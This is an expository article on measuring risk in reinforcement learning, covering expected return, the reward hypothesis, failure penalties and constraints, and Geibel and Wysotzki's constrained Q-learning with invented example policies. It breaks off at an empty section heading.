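# Measuring the Risk of a Policy in Reinforcement Learning

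## What the expected return leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward and penalty how to act over a series of steps, in areas such as games, robotics, medical treatment, trading and driving. Researchers usually judge the program by the total reward it earns on average. This average can be high even though some runs end in disaster, so since the 1970s some researchers have looked for another number that describes the risk. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Expectation* that training only for average total reward produces behaviour that remains vulnerable to rare but catastrophic events.

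There is little agreement on how to measure the risk that the expected return leaves out. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 papers selected from five years of work on safe reinforcement learning and found no general definition of risk. Some work defines risk by the randomness of the environment, some by particular bad states, and some by costs or constraints.

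### States, policies and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the learner (the "agent") observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. One example in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It earns a reward of 1 for each can and −3 each time its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

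The probability of each next state s′ and reward r depends only on the current state s and action a, so it is written p(s′, r | s, a). The textbook treats this Markov property as a requirement on the description of the state, not on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it:

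G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, all rewards count equally. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less, and the discounted sum of bounded rewards stays finite even if the process never ends.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return of a policy that starts there. Since the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

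V(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ V(s′)]

The sum runs over every action, next state and reward. The value of a state is the average, over everything that can happen next, of the reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. For example, in the textbook's grid world, an agent moves up, down, left or right with equal probability, γ is 0.9, and a step from the centre cell earns no reward. The four cells around the centre have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 that the textbook lists for the centre. An algorithm can therefore work out the value of a state from the values of its neighbours, without following every episode to the end. Much of the dispute over risk measures is about which of them allow the same shortcut.

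The value is the mean of the return distribution, which is the probability distribution of the return under a fixed policy. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) made this distribution the main object of study in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that it obeys its own recursion, in which the random return from a state has the same distribution as the random reward plus γ times the random return from the random next state. Taking the expectation of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, which keeps only the mean.

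A small process that the same paper uses for another purpose shows how much the expected return can leave out. In its last state, one action gives a reward of 0 for certain, and the other gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability, where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.001, the optimal policy chooses the second action because its mean reward is 0.001, even though its two possible rewards differ by 2.

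### Steady, Fast and Silent

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) point out that even an optimal policy may do badly in some episodes because the process is random. They also describe a separate problem, using the example of a chemical plant where the return is the yield and the plant may explode if temperature or pressure passes a threshold. They think it inappropriate for the return to also reflect the cost of the explosion, for example when human lives are at stake. They call such a condition an error state, meaning a state that is dangerous or undesirable to enter and that ends the episode.

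Three invented policies, all for the same task and from the same starting state, contain both troubles.

| Policy | Return | Probability of an error state | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Fast | 10 with probability 0.95, −20 with probability 0.05 | 0.05 (the crash) | 8.5 |
| Silent | always 9 | 0.2, with no trace in the reward | 9 |

Fast's mean is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5. Silent is like a plant that has already delivered its yield when the vessel bursts. Silent has the highest expected return, followed by Fast and then Steady. If the error state is an explosion, few plant managers would accept that ranking, and more data would not change it, because the means are exact.

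Fast's crash appears in its return distribution as a weight of 0.05 at −20, and only averaging hides it. Silent's failures do not appear in its return distribution. Its return is always 9, one more than Steady's, so an engineer who saw only the returns would choose Silent over Steady.

### What counts as a risk measure

A risk measure turns a random outcome into one number. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, define it as any map from random variables to real numbers, and the expectation itself is their first example. Others are the worst possible outcome and the value at risk, which is the outcome at a chosen quantile. They single out three properties that most of the standard measures share:

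- *Monotonicity*: if one outcome is at least as good as another in every case, its number is at least as high.
- *Translation invariance*: a guaranteed bonus of 3 raises the number by exactly 3.
- *Law invariance*: two outcomes with the same distribution get the same number.

The broad definition also covers variance, which lacks the first two.

Silent returns 9 in every episode and Steady returns 8, so every monotone measure of the return, however cautious, places Silent at or above Steady. Even a ranking by worst return puts Silent first, Steady second and Fast last, at −20. But a measure can also be applied to a variable other than the return, such as one that equals 1 if the episode enters an error state and 0 if it does not. The expectation of this variable is the failure probability, which has a recursion like that of the value and differs across the three policies, at 0, 0.05 and 0.2.

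*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a control engineering survey, illustrates the same freedom of choice with a city's stormwater network. The random quantity is the volume of water the network will release next month into a combined sewer, from which untreated wastewater can reach the environment. An operator could minimise the probability that the volume exceeds a limit, or the average volume in the worst 1% of cases. Wang and Chapman argue that the right assessment depends on the application, and they object to routinely using an expectation, a variance or a probability alone.

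The expected return already accounts for risk if risk means probability times severity, because that product is an expected loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this definition to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power. This is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some risk analysts regard it as the only correct one. For the policy Fast, a crash has probability 0.05 and gives a return 30 below the good result of 10. The product, 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, is exactly the gap between 10 and Fast's mean return of 8.5.

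Suppose the crash were five times rarer and five times worse, with a return of −140 and a probability of 0.01. Its probability times its shortfall from the usual return of 10 would still be 0.01 × 150 = 1.5. A return of 7 in half of all episodes gives the same product, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The mean return is 8.5 in all three cases, so neither the mean nor the product distinguishes frequent small losses from rare, severe ones.

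Whether they should differ is partly a moral question. The encyclopedia compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so someone who weighs all deaths equally and minimises the expected number must choose the second. Many people want to avoid large disasters more than in proportion to their size, and the expected value doesn't account for that preference. It is still a legitimate candidate for a measure of risk, and often a sensible one for small, frequent losses, but there are others.

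### Which way is up

From here on, outcomes are returns and higher is better, so the bad tail of a distribution is on the left. Much of the finance and control literature uses costs or losses instead, where lower is better and the bad tail is on the right. Converting between the two requires a minus sign, but the notation is little help in seeing where it belongs. Bellemare and colleagues use Z for a random return, while Wang and Chapman use it for a random cost. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) uses r, the usual symbol for a reward, for its cost functions.

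Papers also define quantile levels differently. For the value at risk at the worst 5% of outcomes, the level is 0.05 in Wang and Chapman's formula and 0.95 in Benyamine and colleagues'. Confusing any of these conventions can turn a cautious criterion into a reckless one. Jonnalagadda and colleagues warn of such a case in their own method, where caution corresponds to a negative parameter. Part of their derivation multiplies values by that parameter, which reverses their order, so a program that maximised the scaled values would pick the worst action instead of the best.

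### Chance and ignorance

An outcome can be uncertain because the world is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because nobody knows the probabilities (epistemic uncertainty). *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, points out that the expected return does not measure the variability from either source.

Benyamine and colleagues give a simple example. A process earns 1 at each step, then either continues, with probability X, or ends. If X is known to be 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the length of the process is random but its value is fixed: V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × V, which gives about 1.82. If X could instead be anything from 0 to 1, the value is 1/(1 − 0.9X), which ranges from 1 to 10, so the expected return is itself random. Benyamine and colleagues apply their risk measure to this randomness in the expected return. Bellemare and colleagues state that their return distribution describes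 only chance within the process, not uncertainty about its probabilities.

More experience reduces an agent's ignorance of its environment but not the randomness in it. A robot in a world without randomness may fall into a hole because it has not yet learned where the hole is. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues class this as a risk of exploration, which enough knowledge removes. More knowledge does not prevent Fast's crashes, because their probability is already known and remains 0.05 in every episode.

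Real cases mix the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook devices such as fair dice, and treating a probability as known is a simplification, though often a useful one. This simplification can hide uncertainty about how policies rank. For example, Fast has a mean of 10 − 30p, where p is the probability of a crash. Its mean is higher than Silent's if p is below about 0.033, and lower than Steady's if p is above about 0.067. An engineer who has seen one crash in twenty runs cannot rule out either case. In what follows, risk means chance under a fixed and known model, except in passages explicitly about ignorance of the model.

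### Four views of the second number

The first view is that whoever wrote Silent's reward forgot to penalize the error state, and that adding a penalty, like the soda-can robot's −3, would remove the need for a second number.

Geibel and Wysotzki argue that the failure probability should be treated separately from the expected return. They look for the policy with the highest value among those whose failure probability stays below a threshold that the user sets.

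A third group of researchers measures how the return of the whole episode is distributed, for instance by its variance or the average of the worst 5% of returns. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) calls such one-time measures static and lists ease of interpretation among their main advantages.

The fourth view is that risk should be reassessed at every step, using a dynamic risk measure. The measure evaluates the next reward together with the risk-adjusted value of what follows, so a plan that ranks best today still ranks best when its later steps arrive.

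## The view that expected return is enough if the reward is right

On this view, if expected return ranks Silent first, the mistake is in the reward, not in the use of expected return. The view rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. Under this hypothesis, every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Someone who cares about explosions as well as yield would then need only a reward that reflects how much they care about each.

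### From preferences to rewards

The main argument for the hypothesis comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. They set four conditions on a rational person's preferences:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
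- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

They proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if those preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

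Utility need not be proportional to return, so an expected utility can express a dislike of risk. If a return of −20 has utility 0 and a return of 10 has utility 1, Fast has an expected utility of 0.95, and a person who prefers Steady must give a return of 8 a utility above 0.95. A linear utility function would give it 28/30, or about 0.93, so a slight curve is enough to reverse the ranking. Utilities can also apply to whole episodes instead of returns, so an episode that returns 9 and ends in an explosion can have a far lower utility than one with the same return that ends safely.

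The theorem concerns a single choice and does not supply a reward for every step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what the step-by-step version requires. Under the four conditions alone, the reward for a step can simply be the rise in utility that the step brings to the history so far. These rises add up to the utility of the whole episode, but computing them may require a memory of everything since the start. To obtain a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ(t), whatever the two futures are. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of step t followed by history h is

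u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This has the form of the Bellman equation, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached nearly the same form by assuming that preferences about the future do not depend on the past. They found that the usual plain sum of rewards requires a stronger assumption.

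Bowling and colleagues' theorem only specifies which goals the reward hypothesis fits, so they don't regard it as confirming or refuting the hypothesis. The dispute over risk is then about which axiom a cautious person breaks, and whether they are wrong to break it.

### Caution that depends on the past

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher mean, 5.5, but many people would prefer the first. If utility is the square root of the total return, the first policy also has the higher expected utility, about 2.24 (√5) compared with about 1.66 (half of √11).

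Now suppose the agent faces the same choice after collecting 100. The safe option gives √105, or about 10.25. The gamble gives the average of √111 and √100, about 10.27, so the agent should gamble. The state and the options are the same in both cases, but the best action differs. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot produce both choices.

The usual remedy is to add the reward collected so far to the state. The agent can then distinguish arriving with 0 from arriving with 100, and its reward for each step can be the increase in the square root of its total. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this enlarged state maximises the expected utility. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011 to optimise the conditional value at risk, and Bäuerle and Rieder extended it to general expected utilities in 2014. *R2L* applies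 a version of it to route planning, where the aim is to maximise the probability of arriving within a time budget. It includes the remaining time in the state, so standard algorithms such as Q-learning can solve the problem.

Exponential utilities, the basis of the entropic risk measure, do not require the larger state if the return is undiscounted and rewards are never negative. For β > 0, the utility 1 − e^(−βG) satisfies Bowling and colleagues' equation when the step reward is 1 − e^(−βr) and the discount factor is e^(−βr).

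### The price of a failure

Silent needs a different correction because its failures don't affect the return. Suppose the engineer subtracts a penalty λ whenever an episode enters an error state. The episode ends there, so the penalty applies at most once, and in an undiscounted problem the expected penalty is λ times the failure probability ρ. The agent now maximises V − λρ.

| Penalty λ | Steady: 8 | Fast: 8.5 − 0.05λ | Silent: 9 − 0.2λ | Best policy |
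|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.5 | 9 | Silent |
| 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 8.2 | Fast |
| 6 | 8 | 8.2 | 7.8 | Fast |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 6.6 | Steady |

Silent earns 1 more than Steady, but its probability of failure is 0.2 higher, so it falls below Steady once the penalty for failure exceeds 1/0.2 = 5. Steady becomes the best of the three only when the penalty exceeds 10, because Fast is ahead of it until then.

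Discounting weakens the penalty. With γ = 0.9, a charge of 10 after 20 steps counts for only about 1.2 at the start, so the agent can gain by postponing a failure instead of preventing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a penalty large enough to rule out unsafe actions in spite of this. In its model an unsafe state lasts forever and costs C at every step, and an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. The penalty is sufficient if

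C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 if H is 10, but about 193 if H is 50.

*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of failure. This penalty depends on the environment's controllability and diameter, which are roughly how much the agent's actions affect where it ends up and how long it may take to get there. A designer who moves the agent to a new task therefore has to recalibrate the penalty.

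The same is true of a penalty meant only to strike a balance. If the engineer doubles all the returns, the point at which Silent falls below Steady moves from 5 to 10, and a penalty of 6 no longer keeps Silent below Steady. This change in ranking is reasonable if the yield has become twice as valuable. If the engineer has only changed the unit of measurement, it is a mistake that a limit on the failure probability would have avoided.

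Judging by published rewards for autonomous driving, designers often set the penalty for a collision too low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimated how many kilometres per collision a car must achieve before each of several published rewards favours driving over staying put. All nine rewards that allowed this calculation favoured driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. The paper argues that a lenient penalty can't be justified as a way to encourage the learning program to gather experience on the road, because the reward is part of the definition of the task and should not change with the policy. These errors by designers do not refute the reward hypothesis, but they suggest that the condition "if the reward is right" is hard to meet.

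### What a Markov reward cannot express

Skalse and Abate treat a task as a ranking of all policies. They ask when a single Markov reward, with the same states and discount factor, produces that ranking.

When a task combines several rewards, one can prove that the expected return of a single reward captures the task's ranking of policies only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of the rewards. A fixed penalty satisfies this condition if the return and the penalty share a discount factor. Maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold does not, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

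Their result on risk is that if two rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, the two returns can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. Therefore, no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root, logarithm or exponential utility of another's return. The result does not apply to the exponential exception above because its discount factor varies.

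They also consider instructions about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment some reward gives the right ranking, but writing it means listing every state from which the agent can get back to the start. A single reward works in all environments only if the instruction doesn't really depend on the environment.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition of a task is strict. If the task is only to produce one deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward always makes that policy optimal. They prefer to require a correct ranking of all policies because learning programs rarely find the best one in a complex environment, so the order of the imperfect ones also matters. Their result on risk has an exception too: in tree-shaped environments, where each state can be reached by only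 one path, a reward can reproduce any transformation of the return.

### What a richer state repairs

The tree-shaped exception supports the main reply to Skalse and Abate. Adding the collected reward to the state supplies the missing information about the past, so Skalse and Abate's result on utilities depends on how the designer describes the state. Bowling and colleagues make this reply with an example in which the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so the total is always 1. The agent can do this only if the state includes the first reward.

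This is only a partial fix, because a variance penalty also breaks independence. If we score each lottery by its mean minus four times its variance, a sure 1 scores 1 and a sure 0 scores 0, so the first is preferred. If we then mix each half and half with a sure 0, the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The second still scores 0, so it is now preferred.

Even where the repair is complete, it has a practical drawback. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that a policy that depends on past rewards must keep receiving them after training. Robots often learn using motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras that measure the reward and may not be available later.

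In Vamplew and Foale's example, the agent receives 4 points on one of two objectives at random, then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that sees the first reward always scores 4. If a learned model instead supplies the average reward of 2 points on each objective, the agent chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. A different route would have guaranteed it 3. They therefore recommend training with the model's estimates from the start if the real rewards will be unavailable later.

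Enlarging the state also doesn't determine what attitude to take to risk. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that should explore three rooms as evenly as possible but may suffer irreparable damage on its way into one of them. They enlarge the state to record where the robot has been, and still apply a risk measure to the result.

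### Thresholds and their hidden price

A defender of the single reward can also reply that a threshold on failure probability already implies a penalty for failure. If the engineer allows a failure probability of at most 0.1 and may choose a policy at random before each episode, the best choice is Fast with probability 2/3 and Silent with probability 1/3. This mixture has a failure probability of exactly 0.1 and an expected return of about 8.67. Compared with Silent, the engineer gives up about 0.33 of return to reduce the failure probability by 0.1, which implies a penalty of about 3.33 per unit of probability. On this argument, an engineer who refuses to assign a penalty to explosions but tolerates some risk of them has still set one implicitly.

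However, knowing the right penalty is not enough to recover the policy. At a penalty of exactly 10/3, Fast, Silent and every mixture of the two have the same penalised return, about 8.33. An algorithm that maximises this return may choose Silent, which fails twice as often as the engineer allows. At a slightly higher penalty only Fast is optimal, and at a slightly lower one only Silent is. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the belief that the right penalty solves the problem the scalarization fallacy. It can work to keep adjusting the penalty during learning, raising it while the policy violates the limit and lowering it otherwise. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints, but that methods developed for a single reward remain useful as components.

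Recent work combines penalties with additional state variables. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds variables that record whether the system has already broken its limits, then converts the constraint into a penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a variable that tracks the constraint over time and changes the reward by a bounded amount as that variable changes, whereas an earlier method imposed an infinite penalty at the first violation.

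Neither device makes a probability threshold consistent with the axioms. With a limit of 0.1, the engineer prefers Steady to Silent, because Silent breaks the limit. Independence requires that preference to survive when each is mixed half and half with Steady. But the mixture of Silent and Steady has a failure probability of 0.1 and an expected return of 8.5, so it meets the limit and beats Steady's 8, which reverses the preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constraints in general. More memory cannot help, because the utility in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem may already depend on the whole episode. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same distinction for biological goals. The state can include changing weights on several drives, but a minimum requirement on an expectation breaks independence.

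A defender of expected utility can answer that the threshold is at fault. If an engineer rejects Silent but accepts a policy that flips a coin to decide whether to run Silent, the episodes in which Silent runs are no safer than before. This is a serious objection to thresholds as an account of rational preference, but it is weaker against a regulator who only has to set a limit that others can check.

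### Harms without a price

Geibel and Wysotzki object to including human lives in the yield. If they mean that no amount of yield can compensate for any added risk to human lives, their preference violates continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, formalise this kind of preference with a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. They prove that such preferences need a utility with two parts. The first is the probability of safety, and the second is the expected reward, which matters only when the probabilities of safety are equal.

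This rule ranks Steady first, then Fast, then Silent, whatever their returns. It also requires giving up any amount of yield to reduce the failure probability by one in a billion, which few real plant operators would do. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits only goals that people cannot trade against each other, and that such cases may be uncommon. They add that an ordinary reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment. For example, any penalty above 10 also puts Steady first among the three policies here.

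A more practical objection, which a single reward cannot meet, is that expected return doesn't show how often a policy fails. Geibel and Wysotzki point out that a large negative reward generally steers the agent away from error states but leaves the remaining risk unknown. At a penalty of 6, Fast has a penalised value of 8.2, and so would a policy that returned 9.4 before the penalty and failed in one episode out of five. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes abandoning the reward function, partly on the grounds that maximising it destroys interpretability, and tracking goals and constraint violations as separate events. The problem doesn't require going that far. An engineer can keep the penalty for training, but has to estimate the failure probability separately to know which of the two policies is running the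 plant.

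## Risk as the probability of entering an error state

A designer who wants to know how often a policy fails can make that number the measure of risk. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined risk as the probability that a policy enters a fatal state, at a time when most work in the field equated risk with the variance of the return. Geibel and Wysotzki developed the definition for error states, which end the episode:

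ρ(s) = the probability that the policy, started in s, ever enters an error state

The risk ρ(s) is 1 if s is an error state and 0 if s is a harmless end state, such as a goal. For every other state, the risk depends on the policy. Rewards do not appear in the definition, so changing them does not change a given policy's risk.

Variance is a poor substitute for the probability of entering an error state, because a policy that always fails can be perfectly predictable. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that does the same for the goals.

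### A second value function

Failure probability is a value function, so the methods that compute expected returns can compute it too. To prove this, Geibel and Wysotzki add a cost signal c alongside the reward. After any end state, the process moves to one extra state and stays there. The signal c is 1 on the step out of an error state and 0 on every other step.

Let C be the undiscounted sum of these costs over an episode. An episode that enters an error state leaves it exactly once, so C = 1. In every other episode C = 0. Therefore

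E[C] = 1 × P(C = 1) + 0 × P(C = 0) = ρ(s)

The agent incurs the cost when it leaves an error state, not when it enters one, so the formula holds even for an episode that starts in an error state. The proof also requires an undiscounted sum, because with discounting a failure at step t would add γᵗ instead of 1.

As an expected sum, ρ has a Bellman equation like that of V:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ V(s′)]

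ρ(s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) [c + ρ(s′)]

In an ordinary state c is 0, so the failure probability is the average of the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the next state is an error state with probability 0.1, a goal with probability 0.6, and a state whose failure probability is 0.2 with probability 0.3. Then ρ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16.

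### Maximising value under a limit on risk

The lowest possible risk is rarely the aim, since the safest chemical plant may be one that produces nothing. Geibel and Wysotzki instead let the user choose a threshold ω and look for the policy that

maximises the average of V(s) over the starting states, subject to ρ(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s

If ω is too small, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit. The problem is a constrained MDP, in which one expected sum is the objective and others have limits. Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that linear programming can solve the problem when the transition probabilities are known, because expected sums are linear in how often a policy uses each action in each state.

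Geibel and Wysotzki limit the risk from each starting state separately. Many later methods limit only an average, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) argues that individual trajectories can then still violate the constraint. For example, an average limit of 0.1 allows a policy to fail every time from one in ten equally likely starting states if it never fails from the others.

In an ordinary MDP, some policy that takes a fixed action in each state is best from every starting state. Under a limit on risk, the best policy may have to randomise, like the earlier mixture of Fast and Silent, and it may depend on where the episode began.

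For example, suppose episodes starting at A always reach a junction, while those starting at B reach it half the time and otherwise end safely. One exit from the junction returns 8 without risk, and the other returns 9 but fails with probability 0.2. If ω is 0.1, an agent that started at B can always take the risky exit, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that started at A can take it only half the time. The best behaviour at the junction therefore depends on where the episode started.

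Geibel and Wysotzki cite results by Feinberg and Shwartz showing that, if the starting state is fixed and both sums have the same discount factor, the best policy under one constraint needs to choose randomly in at most one state, between two actions. If the discount factors differ and both are below 1, the best policy may also change with time at first, before settling on fixed actions. Geibel and Wysotzki nevertheless search only among policies with one fixed action per state, because these are more efficient to compute and more predictable. Among the three example policies, with ω = 0.1, this restriction gives Fast's 8.5 instead of the mixture's 8.67.

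### Two tables and one weight

Their algorithm extends Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q(s, a), the expected return of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A second table, Q̄(s, a), holds the corresponding failure probability. The agent chooses actions by a score that combines the two:

Q_ξ(s, a) = ξ Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

The weight ξ determines how much the return counts relative to the risk. The algorithm works as follows:

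1. Start with ξ = 0. The score is then just the failure probability with a minus sign, so the agent learns a policy of approximately minimum risk. If even this policy exceeds ω, the limit is too strict.
2. After each step, find the action with the highest score in the new state s′, breaking ties by the higher Q. Move Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′) and Q̄(s, a) towards c + Q̄(s′, a′), where a′ is that action. Both tables use the same a′, so they describe the same policy.
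3. When the policy has settled, raise ξ slightly and continue learning from the existing tables.
4. Stop when the failure probability of some starting state exceeds ω, and keep the last policy that met the limit.

For the three example policies, the scores are 8ξ for Steady, 8.5ξ − 0.05 for Fast and 9ξ − 0.2 for Silent. Steady scores highest when ξ is below 0.1, Fast between 0.1 and 0.3, and Silent above 0.3. With ω = 0.1, the algorithm therefore moves from Steady to Fast, stops when it reaches Silent, and keeps Fast.

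Maximising ξV − ρ gives the same policy as maximising V − ρ/ξ, so 1/ξ is the penalty for a failure. In optimisation, such a penalty on a constraint is called a Lagrange multiplier. Unlike with a penalty in the reward, the user sets the acceptable probability of failure and the algorithm searches for the penalty. However, it can only find policies that are optimal for some penalty, so it misses the mixture.

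### Convergence and oscillation

For a fixed ξ, the algorithm converges if return and risk have the same discount factor, because the score is then an ordinary value function with reward ξr − c. If the risk is an undiscounted failure probability, the return must be undiscounted too. Convergence then also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state, or that at least one does and every policy that doesn't has infinite cost.

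If the return is discounted and the risk is not, the algorithm may oscillate. Suppose ξ = 1 and a risky action adds 0.105 to the discounted return and 0.1 to the failure probability. In the state where the agent takes it, the action raises the score by 0.005. Evaluated from the state one step earlier, with γ = 0.9, it adds only 0.0945 to the return but still adds 0.1 to the risk, which lowers the score by 0.0055, so no fixed choice is best for both states. Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that the algorithm still converges, possibly to a suboptimal policy, if the process can never return to an earlier state.

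### The grid-world experiment

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the algorithm on a 6 × 6 grid with 11 error states along its left and bottom edges. One goal is in the top-right corner, far from the error states, and the other is at the bottom left, next to them. The agent can choose to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the other three directions instead. It receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold ω is 0.13.

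The reward includes no penalty for errors, but an agent that enters an error state can no longer reach a goal. The worst return is 0 for every policy, so it cannot be used to rank them.

With ξ = 0, the agent learns a minimum-risk policy that often heads for the distant, safer goal. All 25 squares outside the error states have a failure probability below 0.13, and the mean value over the starting squares is 0.442. With ξ = 4, it learns the maximum-value policy, which raises the mean value to 0.46 but makes two more squares unsafe. One of them is in the fifth column of the second row from the bottom. From there, the maximum-value policy goes left to the nearby goal, along a row where any slip downwards is a failure, while the minimum-risk policy goes up and away from the edge.

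The algorithm stops at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two. This policy takes the short route to the nearby goal from some squares, but not from the two squares where that route is too risky, so the risk from each of the 25 squares stays within the limit.

Convergence is not guaranteed here because the return is discounted and the risk is not. Geibel and Wysotzki attribute the stable result to a learning rate that falls towards zero, which would eventually suppress oscillation whether or not the policy was the best available. The experiment shows that the method can find a compromise in a small problem with a table entry for every state and action, and that the return at stake may be small, about 4% here. Geibel and Wysotzki also applied the method to a feed tank with continuous states, using neural networks instead of tables.

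### What discounting does to a probability

One way to prevent oscillation is to discount the risk at the same rate as the return. A failure at step t then has weight γᵗ. For a failure at step 50, the weight is 0.61 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.005 at γ = 0.9. The discounted risk therefore never exceeds the true failure probability and may be far below it. A policy that is certain to fail at step 22 has a discounted risk of 0.098 at γ = 0.9, so it meets a threshold of 0.1.

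*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that a small discounted value may mean either a less likely failure or a later one. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove that a discounted safety value is the probability of staying safe until a random stopping time, where the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. The discounted risk is then the probability of failing before the stop, which comes after about 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99 and about 10 at γ = 0.9. This is a reasonable measure for a robot that runs for about that long, but not for one that runs all day.

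Discounting makes learning easier because each round of updates shrinks the largest error in the estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so the estimates converge to a single solution. Without discounting, a state where the agent can stay forever gives the equation ρ(s) = ρ(s), which any number satisfies. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to decide when to stop raising ξ. In the grid world, this led to the same policy as before.

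Discounting lowers the estimated probability, so a policy looks safer than it is if the estimate is of failure, and worse if it is of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of reaching a target without a violation. It therefore uses a correction factor, which made the estimates much less pessimistic.

### When failure is certain in the long run

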